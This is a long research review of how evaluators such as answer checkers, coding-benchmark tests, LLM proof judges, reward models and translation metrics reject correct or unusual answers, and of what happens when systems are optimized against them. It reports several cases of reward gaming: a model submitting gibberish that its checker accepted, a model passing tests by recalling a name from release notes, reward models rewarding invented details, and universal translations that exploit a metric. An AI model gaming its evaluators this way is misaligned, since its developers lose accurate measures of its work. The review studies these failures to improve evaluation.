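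The favoritism in *Who Judges Matters* is about as large as this explanation would require. If predictability accounted for 61% of the 6.7-point advantage, it would contribute about 4 points for a difference in surprise of 0.69 or more, or at most 6 points per unit. OLMo-2's judges favored predictable text by a similar amount. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different texts and counted inconsistent verdicts differently.

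Unmeasured quality probably explains some of the rest. Wataoka and colleagues used conversations that include answers by weak early chatbots, whose unpredictable answers were probably often bad. In the story experiment, the lean in answers to "more creative" shrank to within 5 points of zero when the researchers held each judge's own verdict on "better" fixed. But if that verdict is itself biased toward predictable stories, holding it fixed removes the effect they were looking for.

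In the story experiment, nearly all of the drop in surprise measured with outside models came during SFT, when the models being trained were imitating examples and had not yet learned from preferences. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that preference data makes chatbots write predictably. But when surprise was measured with each family's own trained model, it fell further after DPO, so preference training may have strengthened a style particular to the family.

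It is still unclear whether reward models favor predictable text. They learn directly from ratings like those Zhang and colleagues studied, so they are the evaluators most likely to pick up the raters' preference. But Nik Khah and Bahreini tested only language models prompted to judge, and Fein and colleagues measured resemblance to particular models, not predictability in general. Estimating α for reward models would require answers whose quality people or a computer had checked separately.

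## Correct answers rejected in mathematics, code and science

Researchers can seldom say for certain how good a story or a translation is, but in mathematics, programming and physics they can usually establish whether an answer is right. They can then count an evaluator's mistakes directly:

false-rejection rate = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

This rate doesn't show why the evaluator rejected an answer. It may reject one for its format, such as "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours", or because the solution uses an unusual method. Only rejecting unusual methods penalizes novelty in the full sense, since an oddly formatted answer may contain no new idea. Most of the available figures concern formats, implementation details or mistakes in the answer key. The evidence on methods comes from a few studies of LLM judges that grade proofs, and none of them reports how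 often a judge rejects a valid proof because of its method.

### Answer checkers in mathematical training

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems with known answers. An answer checker, usually a program with hand-written rules, extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the known answer. The checker ignores the reasoning, so an original derivation gets the same score as a textbook one, as long as its final answer is in a form the rules cover.

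*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four training collections. GPT-4o decided which answers really matched the key, and it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a collection of harder problems. One checker rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions.

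The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the hardest problems, whose answers are difficult to match by rule. A checker can therefore get worse as the models it trains improve, but the trend doesn't show that stronger models answer more originally.

In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model answered each of about 250,000 problems four times, and a checker called Prime Verifier marked 226,000 of the answers wrong. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, whereas the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The checker accepted at most 774,000 of about a million answers, so its false-rejection rate was at least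 87 ÷ (87 + 774), or about 10%, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

The most common causes of these rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the answer key, formatting, and notation (such as an inequality where the key has an interval), none of which makes a solution novel.

Xu and colleagues also counted false rejections while training two small models. On average, about 20% of the models' attempts were correct answers that the checker marked wrong. The share of problems with at least one such attempt rose to about half by the end of training. The researchers think it rose because the models tried more varied formats, but the share is cumulative, so it could not fall. Each problem received 96 attempts over the run, and even a constant 0.7% chance of a false rejection per attempt would have affected half of the problems.

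### What a language model adds as a checker

A language model can match "three hours" to "180 minutes" without a rule for converting units. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model review every answer that the rules had rejected. This combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right. A model trained with it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for a model trained with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong language model as the checker matters most when answers are hard to verify, and less for competition problems, where most answers are plain numbers.

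The drawback is more false acceptances. Huang and colleagues trained their small checker further, and it became more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps, a model trained with this checker had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. In a separate test, the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of answers consisting of an empty symbol, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. xVerify, a checker that gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2% and remained reliable throughout a training run.

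A checker that accepts gibberish is making a serious mistake, but a simple preference for predictable text can't be the reason, because gibberish is about as atypical as an answer can be.

### Tests that demand one implementation

For code, tests replace the answer key. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code to fix it. Hidden tests taken from the project developers' own fix then check whether the change works. In principle, any change that solves the problem should pass.

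In practice it often doesn't, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

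| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The tests cover three problems with a function, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Both percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't measure how many correct solutions the tests reject.

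Only some of these rejections penalize unusual methods. The `get_annotation` test rejects a fix that follows the developers' own approach but gives the function another name. It also rejects a fix that uses a different method and needs no such function, and the audit doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Tests for features missing from the description will reject even the most conventional fix for the problem described.

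Original work is most clearly at a disadvantage on tasks that a model can pass by remembering the existing solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew the name from the software's release notes. A model that had worked out its own fix would probably have failed.

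OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, including some with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. According to the audit, other tests are too strict because developers write them to check one particular change and have no reason to allow for every other change that would have worked.

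To estimate how often tests reject correct solutions, the software company Datacurve had ten AI systems attempt 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks three times each. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These rates depend on an LLM judge, which decided which solutions were correct. Datacurve was also promoting a competing benchmark, for which it reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. With only 30 tasks, a few bad tasks could account for much of the 24%.

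Stricter tests can catch more bad solutions but also reject more good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project, SWE-ABS, that added tests to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its developers found that for 53 tasks the new tests depended on the particular behavior of the original fix, and revised or removed those tests. The revised set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before. Some of these may still be false rejections, because the new tests also depend on assumptions about what a correct solution does.

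Researchers who study false acceptances sometimes assume that false rejections don't occur. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass the tests. Its main analysis counts every change that fails the tests as one the maintainers would reject, partly because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, suggests that this screening missed many unfair tests. If so, METR's analysis may understate how many AI-written changes maintainers would accept.

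### When the answer key is wrong

An evaluator can also reject a correct answer because the expert who wrote the key made a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts in the field. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and an LLM judge could add its own errors when comparing them, so the questions specify numerical values and ask for numbers. For example, a question about the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light became a request for two numbers at given masses. This removed most differences in format, but two questions still left some conventions open, so the key accepts more than one answer for them.

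The best system, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 answers right. At first it appeared to have made several more errors, so Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had contributed those problems. The experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers all matched the corrected versions. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrections. They describe the problems as applications of known techniques that require no great originality, so the rejected answers were probably accurate calculations by familiar methods.

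Mistakes like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong. A weak model that gets half of the problems right will be marked wrong on about 52% of them, and only about 4% of those verdicts will be false rejections. A model that gets 98% right will be marked wrong on about 6%, and two thirds of those verdicts will be false rejections. Rechecking every disagreement, as Chandra and colleagues did, corrects the false rejections but doesn't reveal cases in which the model and the expert made the same mistake.

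An LLM judge may not notice that its answer key is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had language models grade students' physics answers with access to a correct solution, a deliberately false one or none. Gemini's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.845 when it had no solution and 0.744 when it had the false one. With the false solution, the models gave almost no marks to some correct answers because they differed from it. Correct solutions made the grading more accurate, but a judge given a solution may treat any departure from it as an error.

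### Valid proofs that take another route

Grading a proof means judging the reasoning itself, so an unusual method can lose marks. The most direct evidence of this comes from *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which the language model o3-mini graded 30 students' answers to a five-part question from an undergraduate computer science course. The model had the grading scheme and the instructor's solution. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant also graded each answer. The assistants agreed with each other on the quality of the solution in 87% of cases, while the model agreed with the graduate assistant in 67%.

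In the disagreements, the model sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave it a lower mark if the approach was very different. This penalizes unusual methods, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened. The model also treated minor errors as major ones and demanded steps that students in the course were allowed to skip. These findings come from one question in one course, graded by a single small model.

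*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured false rejections but did not sort them by cause. Five language models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts and seven LLM judges graded them. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. The highest false-rejection rate among the judges was 12.3%, for DeepSeek-V3. False acceptances were far more common. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

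DeepSeek-V3 passed 72% of the proofs, the closest to the experts' 68%, but only because its errors partly canceled out. Out of every 100 proofs, it rejected about 8 that the experts had passed and passed about 13 that the experts had rejected.

Gonzalez and colleagues interpret its false rejections as a failure to generalize beyond standard proof templates, but they did not test this by comparing standard proofs with unusual ones. In complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were much harsher than the experts, they suggest instead that the judges required every step to be written out, while the experts let proofs omit steps that any specialist would know. Such a judge could reject a routine proof for being brief. The researchers also acknowledge that their experts may have wrongly rejected some valid but non-standard proofs, in which case a judge that made the same mistake would look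 accurate.

Other studies also find that judges are mostly too lenient. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) identifies over-grading as the main problem. In one example, a model gave the same flawed solution 7 points in all 16 gradings, while a human grader gave it 5. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes some cases where its grader was too harsh. The grader gave very low scores to solutions that began with a failed attempt and then restarted with a correct proof. It also marked down a valid coordinate approach after the writer had mislabeled a point. In both cases the grader seems to have reacted more to untidy presentation than to originality.

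A lenient judge could still be harsher on unusual proofs than on standard ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often a judge rejects complete proofs that resemble the reference solution with how often it rejects those that don't. QEDBench's proofs and expert grades would be a good starting point.

### One answer key, one reference translation

A single answer key causes the same kind of error as a single reference translation, which led BLEU to give a score of zero to a correct sentence about the East Asian economy. Both use one person's version as the standard. But a numerical answer has only one value, however it is written, so a program can in principle convert every correct version into the same form. Better conversion rules, or questions that ask for plain numbers, can therefore remove most rejections over format. Translations cannot be converted this way, because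 two good translations of a sentence may differ slightly in meaning and emphasis.

Proofs written in ordinary language are more like translations, because a problem can have several valid proofs with hardly a step in common, and a reference solution shows only one. Proof-checking software such as Lean accepts any valid proof regardless of method, but someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, which takes a lot of work.

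Translation researchers tried to solve this problem by adding references. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) did something similar for competition mathematics. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro group them by similarity. The model then graded each new solution using the group most similar to it. On one set of solutions written by language models, its average error was 2.32 points out of 7 without a reference and 2.27 with a similar reference. The error fell to between 1.26 and 1.50 when the model also used the reference to work out how many points each step deserved.

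Most of the improvement was in partial credit for incomplete solutions. The model already gave nearly all complete solutions high scores without a reference, so there were few false rejections to correct. Mahdavi and colleagues did not compare the most similar reference with one chosen at random, which would have shown how much a grader underrates a solution when the only reference uses another method. A truly new proof would have no close match on the forum, just as a rare but correct phrase may be missing from every reference translation.

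## What happens when systems are optimized against an evaluator

Most of the studies so far scored texts that already existed. When developers optimize a system against an evaluator, the evaluator's errors also affect what the system writes next. Translation researchers have optimized systems this way for more than twenty years, with both good and absurd results.

### Tuning to BLEU

In 2003, Franz Josef Och proposed minimum error rate training, which became the usual way to tune statistical translation systems. These systems give each candidate translation several scores, such as one for matching the source phrases and one for fluency, and add them up using weights. Minimum error rate training searches for the weights that produce the best BLEU score on a set of sentences with reference translations.

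The program adjusts one weight at a time. Suppose candidate A scores 3 for matching the source and 1 for fluency, while candidate B scores 2 for each. If matching the source has a weight of 1 and fluency has a weight of *w*, A's total is 3 + *w* and B's is 2 + 2*w*, so B scores higher when *w* is above 1. If B is closer to the reference, the program sets *w* above 1, unless that would lower BLEU more through other sentences than it raises it through this one. It then moves on to the next weight, and continues until BLEU stops rising.

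Tuning a translation system to a metric changes which of its own candidate translations it ranks highest, but can't give it new phrases. Even so, it pushes every system tuned to the same metric toward the wording of the references. That may be one reason the six statistical systems in the 2005 Arabic evaluation were so alike, although they were also trained on the same collection of translations.

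### Training that favors likely words

Later translation systems use neural networks, which developers can train further with reinforcement learning. The system writes a translation, a metric such as BLEU scores it, and training raises the probability of the words in it, with larger increases for higher scores.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system this way, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad, the score still rose to 30.72.

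They suspect that much of the gain came from making the system more confident in words it already favored. Suppose a system chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and every choice earns a reward of 1. Training raises the common word's internal score by 0.1 each time the system picks it and lowers that score by 0.9 each time the system picks the rare word. These changes cancel out on average, but the system has a 35% chance of never picking the rare word in ten tries, and much rarer words may not come up during the whole training run.

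In a simulation with about 30,000 tokens, Choshen and colleagues gave the best token a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens a reward of 1, and all others 0. The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation system, when the next token in the reference translation was not the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. A system can therefore fail to learn a good but unusual wording even when the evaluator gives that wording the highest score.

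*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) found that rewards matter more when the system has something new to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a translation system to a kind of text it had not been trained on. Rewards based on BLEU raised its score from 20.35 to as much as 24.86, or 27.08 when training compared several translations of each sentence. A constant reward brought no notable improvement, although it concentrated probability on the most likely tokens even more than the BLEU rewards did. When the new text resembled the old, no method gained much more than half a point, which may explain why Choshen and colleagues saw so little effect.

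Sampling more varied translations during training also helped move the reference's words out of the lowest ranks. Developers can therefore reduce the tendency to favor likely words, though every version of the training still made the system's top choices more probable. Both studies measured success with BLEU, the same metric they used as a reward, so neither shows whether people would have preferred the new translations.

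### Choosing the translation that agrees with the others

Developers can also use a metric to choose among a system's translations without changing the system. By default, most neural systems use beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. This often favors a literal rendering. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence that a system translated as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'." One human translator wrote that it occurred "predictably", and another that it happened "on cue". The system gave its own version at least four million times the probability of either human translation.

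Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces beam search with three steps. The system first writes many candidate translations at random, according to its own probabilities. A metric then scores each candidate using the other candidates as references. Finally, the system outputs the candidate with the highest average score:

average score of *h* = (1/N) × Σ u(*h*, *y*)

Here *u* is the metric, and *y* runs over the N candidates that serve as references. Suppose the system has written the three translations above, and a metric that recognizes similar meanings gives these scores:

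| Candidate | Against "with announcement" | Against "predictably" | Against "on cue" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "with announcement" | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| "predictably" | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| "on cue" | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.50 |

"Predictably" wins because another candidate has nearly the same meaning. A word-overlap metric would miss this, since "predictably" and "on cue" have no words in common. But the method also favors consensus. If the system writes the literal version nine times and "on cue" once, each literal copy exactly matches eight others and easily wins.

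Freitag and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates per sentence and tried several metrics. Professional translators then marked errors in the results under the MQM scheme. These are some results for English to German, where fewer error points are better:

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | BLEURT | Error points from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Best average by BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
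| Best average by YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| Best average by BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Written by a human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Of the automatic methods, only choosing translations by BLEURT was significantly better than beam search, and an older version of BLEURT did about equally well (1.57 points). For German to English, choosing by BLEURT reduced the error points from 0.35 to 0.27, but the study doesn't mark this difference as significant.

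Selecting translations with BLEURT, a learned metric, led to less predictable text, the opposite of what we would expect if BLEURT simply gave higher scores to predictable text. The average log-probability of a translation fell from −11.5 with beam search to −24.4, closer to the human translation's −38.0. Random sampling can't explain the drop, because translations selected with BLEU from the same kind of samples averaged −11.2. Experts found fewer errors in the translations selected with BLEURT, although BLEU fell by nine points, which would have looked like a serious setback to anyone using BLEU alone.

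### When the metric can no longer judge the result

The same results show why developers can't trust a metric after optimizing for it. Freitag and colleagues tested five metrics, counting both versions of BLEURT, and each gave its highest score to the translations it had helped to choose. YiSi-1 scored the translations chosen with it above those from beam search, but the experts found more errors in them.

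BLEURT correctly scored the human translation above the beam-search output. But it gave even higher scores to the translations it had helped to choose, which received four times as many error points from experts as the human translation. These translations were better than the beam-search output, but by much less than you would expect from their BLEURT scores. The human translation scored 4.0 BLEURT points higher than beam search and had 1.64 fewer error points. The translations BLEURT helped to choose scored 7.4 BLEURT points higher than beam search but had only 0.37 fewer error points.

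Checking the result with a different metric may not help if the two metrics are related. The older version of BLEURT had no part in choosing these translations, but it also scored them above the human one, 43.9 to 37.1. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) reports that neural metrics overrate translations chosen by other neural metrics as well as by themselves. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference and found that it also arises when developers use a metric to filter training data. Metric interference probably explains why COMET-22 agreed better with people in the 2025 competition once Lavie and colleagues left out systems likely to have been trained on such metrics.

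Optimization can also expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose translations and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. A metric that compares overall meaning may give almost the same score to a translation that has 1932 instead of 1936. In an ordinary comparison, this matters only when a system happens to get a number wrong, but a metric that chooses among hundreds of candidates has many more chances to pick one with a wrong number. Training COMET on additional artificial examples did not fully solve the problem.

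Training a system to maximize a metric can cause worse failures than using the metric to choose among its outputs, because training can change the kind of text the system writes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained systems to maximize different metrics and discovered universal translations, which are texts that a metric scores highly almost regardless of the reference. A system that finds one can output it for every sentence. Freitag and colleagues probably avoided this because they only chose among samples from an ordinary translation system, which would rarely produce a text unrelated to the source.

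### Where language models lose variety

Chatbots from different developers often produce very similar text. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. On 100 open-ended prompts, responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, while the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts is usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

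Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. More than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that models given a list of the most common names to avoid began to overuse other names, many of them invented, so the repetition isn't tied to a few particular words.

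One of the four models in the lighthouse study, Olmo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Only 3.8% of the stories used in its post-training (all training after the base model) contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in SFT (imitating examples), 8.0% in DPO (learning from ranked pairs) and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. The higher share in DPO doesn't show whether the preference data favors such stories, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, and the rejected stories may contain the words just as often.

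The 3.8% may also be a misleading comparison. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, so they are unlikely to feature a lighthouse keeper named Elias, whereas the experiment's prompts left everything open. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content toward the safest stories, but they do not establish the cause.

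Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage of Olmo 3's training. They had each version of the model answer prompts from 15 tasks 16 times and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero versions skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity:

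| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for all of Think's net loss of diversity. For Instruct, SFT accounts for 58% of the loss and DPO for 35%. That 58% comes from Think's SFT, because Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT, when it had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct's own SFT restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains the difference. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The researchers also suggest that DPO reduced Think's diversity less because little was left.

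These figures limit how much of the loss an evaluator can have caused directly. During SFT, nothing scores the model's answers, and the reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct. A learned evaluator could therefore have acted directly only through DPO, which removed 4 points of diversity from Think and 23 from Instruct. Even then, an LLM judge ranked only some of Instruct's preference pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories likewise became more predictable mainly during SFT. Evaluators could still have contributed indirectly, because other chatbots wrote many of the SFT examples, and their developers may have trained them with reward models.

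### How much of the loss is harmful

A model that makes fewer mistakes also gives less varied answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers. For tasks with precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. In programming, 38% remained on one set of problems and less than 10% on another. The rest of each drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers.

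The same reasoning applies to RL-Zero, which kept most of its diversity but improved less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, while Think solved 93%.

Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect answers. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while those from Think and Instruct were as varied as 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Those stories may well have been better, but a judge that sees one pair at a time can't penalize a model for writing similar stories each time it gets the same prompt.

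The trained models' stories also used a more varied vocabulary than the base model's, even as their meanings became more alike. A measure based only on wording would have missed this loss of variety. Similarly, an evaluator might reward new phrasing and still steer a model toward a handful of plots.

### Models that are too varied

The studies of SFT seem to disagree about whether more training data helps. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote less varied stories as they trained on more instruction examples and as they fitted those examples better. Among the public versions of two model families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger chatbots mostly wrote less varied ones. This comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT, because the chatbots' developers also used preference training.

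Skobelev and colleagues found that more SFT brought variety closer to the human level. They measured it with a ratio:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two human answers match

A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers match each other twice as often as people's do, so the effective number of choices is half as large. Four chatbots answered survey questions as members of particular demographic groups, and the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of them. After training on more than about 3,000 answers from real respondents, all four were within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from that level. One model that started close to it rose to 2.2 on one of the surveys before it recovered.

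The two studies are compatible if SFT moves a model toward the level of variety in its fine-tuning examples. Answers from thousands of survey respondents vary more than a chatbot's answers do, while instruction data covers a narrower range than the web text a base model learns from. More fine-tuning data would then increase or reduce variety depending on its source.

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues had the same four chatbots write programs and compared the structure of these programs with that of programs submitted by people. Before the additional training, each Gemma model's programs were more alike than the human ones, and each Qwen model's were less alike. The lowest ratio was 0.74, where 1 matches the human programs. Training on human programs moved all four models closer to 1. But the human programs had all been accepted as correct solutions, while the models'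 programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes.

### Odd features that earn high scores

Evaluators can also reward text for being odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

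During training, one reward encouraged answers that suited this personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received a higher average reward than those without either word in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. The reward may have favored a generally playful style rather than the words themselves, but training still made the words more common.

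The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI believes later training reinforced it, because developers reused some of the models' answers as SFT examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

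A goblin in an explanation of tax law is an unusual choice, and the reward favored it. The model's answers still became less varied, because it learned to repeat what had scored well. An evaluator that scores each answer separately can't detect repetition across answers, so a preference for novelty can also make a model repetitive.

OpenAI found this preference only after users and employees had noticed the goblins. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to search for such preferences before training. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and suggests features that might explain the difference. Other models then add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. If the reward model scores answers higher with the feature and an LLM judge prefers them without it, the feature counts as a possible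 bias. The program keeps the strongest candidates, creates variations of them and repeats the test.

The researchers applied this to a Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They tested 17 suspected biases on new prompts and confirmed 10. In one test on political questions, putting three spaces between words raised answers' scores by an average of 0.41, but the judge preferred the version with extra spaces only 3% of the time. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the score by 2.52. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies a 93% chance that the reward model prefers the version with invented details, whereas the judge preferred it 16% of the time.

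The reward model did not favor oddities in general. In the same search, spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 and repeated words by 0.76. Invented details make an answer look more like a normal, well-informed one, so they aren't odd in the relevant sense. The search was designed to find features that the reward model rewards and the judge penalizes, so it could only detect false acceptances. Wang and colleagues note that the method works for any two evaluators. It could search directly for false rejections by looking for features that the judge rewards and the reward model penalizes.

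A bias in a reward model doesn't necessarily reach the language model trained with it. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may hardly ever write text with some of these features. Triple spaces are probably too rare for training to reinforce. Goblins were also rare, but a model instructed to be playful wrote about them often enough for the reward to take effect.

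## Which countermeasures have been tested

Developers have tried four ways to counter a bias against unusual text. Two change the evaluator, through either the ratings it learns from or the way its score is calculated. The other two change the objective used to train a language model or the prompt given to the trained model. These usually leave the evaluator unchanged and are meant to keep the model's writing varied despite the bias. Most trials have tested these last two methods, so they measured how much a model's answers differ rather than how often an evaluator rejects good answers.

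### Better ratings and better pairs

If raters favor familiar text, developers can look for better raters. According to Gehrmann, many metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can still improve them. But experts who can judge long texts are hard to hire.

Developers can also ask raters to judge creativity instead of general helpfulness. For *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 200,000 responses that people had written in over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. Between 2 and 75 people had rated each response for creativity. The researchers then used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer the more creative response in each pair. The model outperformed existing chatbots, including GPT-4o, on the researchers' automatic measures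 of novelty, diversity and surprise.

Averaging ratings can hide what makes a work unusual. Suppose ten people rate two stories from 1 to 5. One story gets ten 3s, and the other gets five 1s and five 5s. Both average 3, so an evaluator trained on averages learns to score them equally, although half the readers loved the second story. An evaluator trained to predict the full spread of ratings could tell them apart. Ismayilzada and colleagues had enough ratings to try this, but they combined the ratings into one score and trained only on samples with full agreement, which they acknowledge may hide real disagreement.

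In the reWordBench experiments, training a reward model on paraphrases hardly reduced its loss of accuracy when answers were paraphrased.

Developers can also change which answers they pair in preference training, which normally contrasts a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead paired a rare, high-quality answer with a common, low-quality one. The model's stories became 74.6% more diverse, and it won about as many quality comparisons as models trained the usual way. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) also balanced the length of the answers, and needed only 3,000 pairs to increase diversity with little or no loss of quality. Both methods still need an evaluator to judge quality, and if it underrates an unusual answer, that answer may never qualify as the preferred one.

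### Correcting the score for predictability

In principle, a developer could cancel typicality bias by adding α × surprise to every score. If α is 0.5, two equally good answers with surprise values of 0.69 and 2.30 gain 0.35 and 1.15 points, which removes the predictable answer's 0.8-point advantage. But if the estimate of α includes real differences in quality, the correction will overrate unusual answers. It would also add 4 points to gibberish with a surprise of 8 per token, and a model trained on the corrected score could learn to write such text.

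Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to correct the judge with examples instead. They searched a set of human-rated texts for those that best fit the suspected bias: probable texts that the judge had overrated and improbable ones that it had underrated. They put eight of these in the judge's prompt with their human ratings, and compared this with giving the same judge eight randomly chosen examples.

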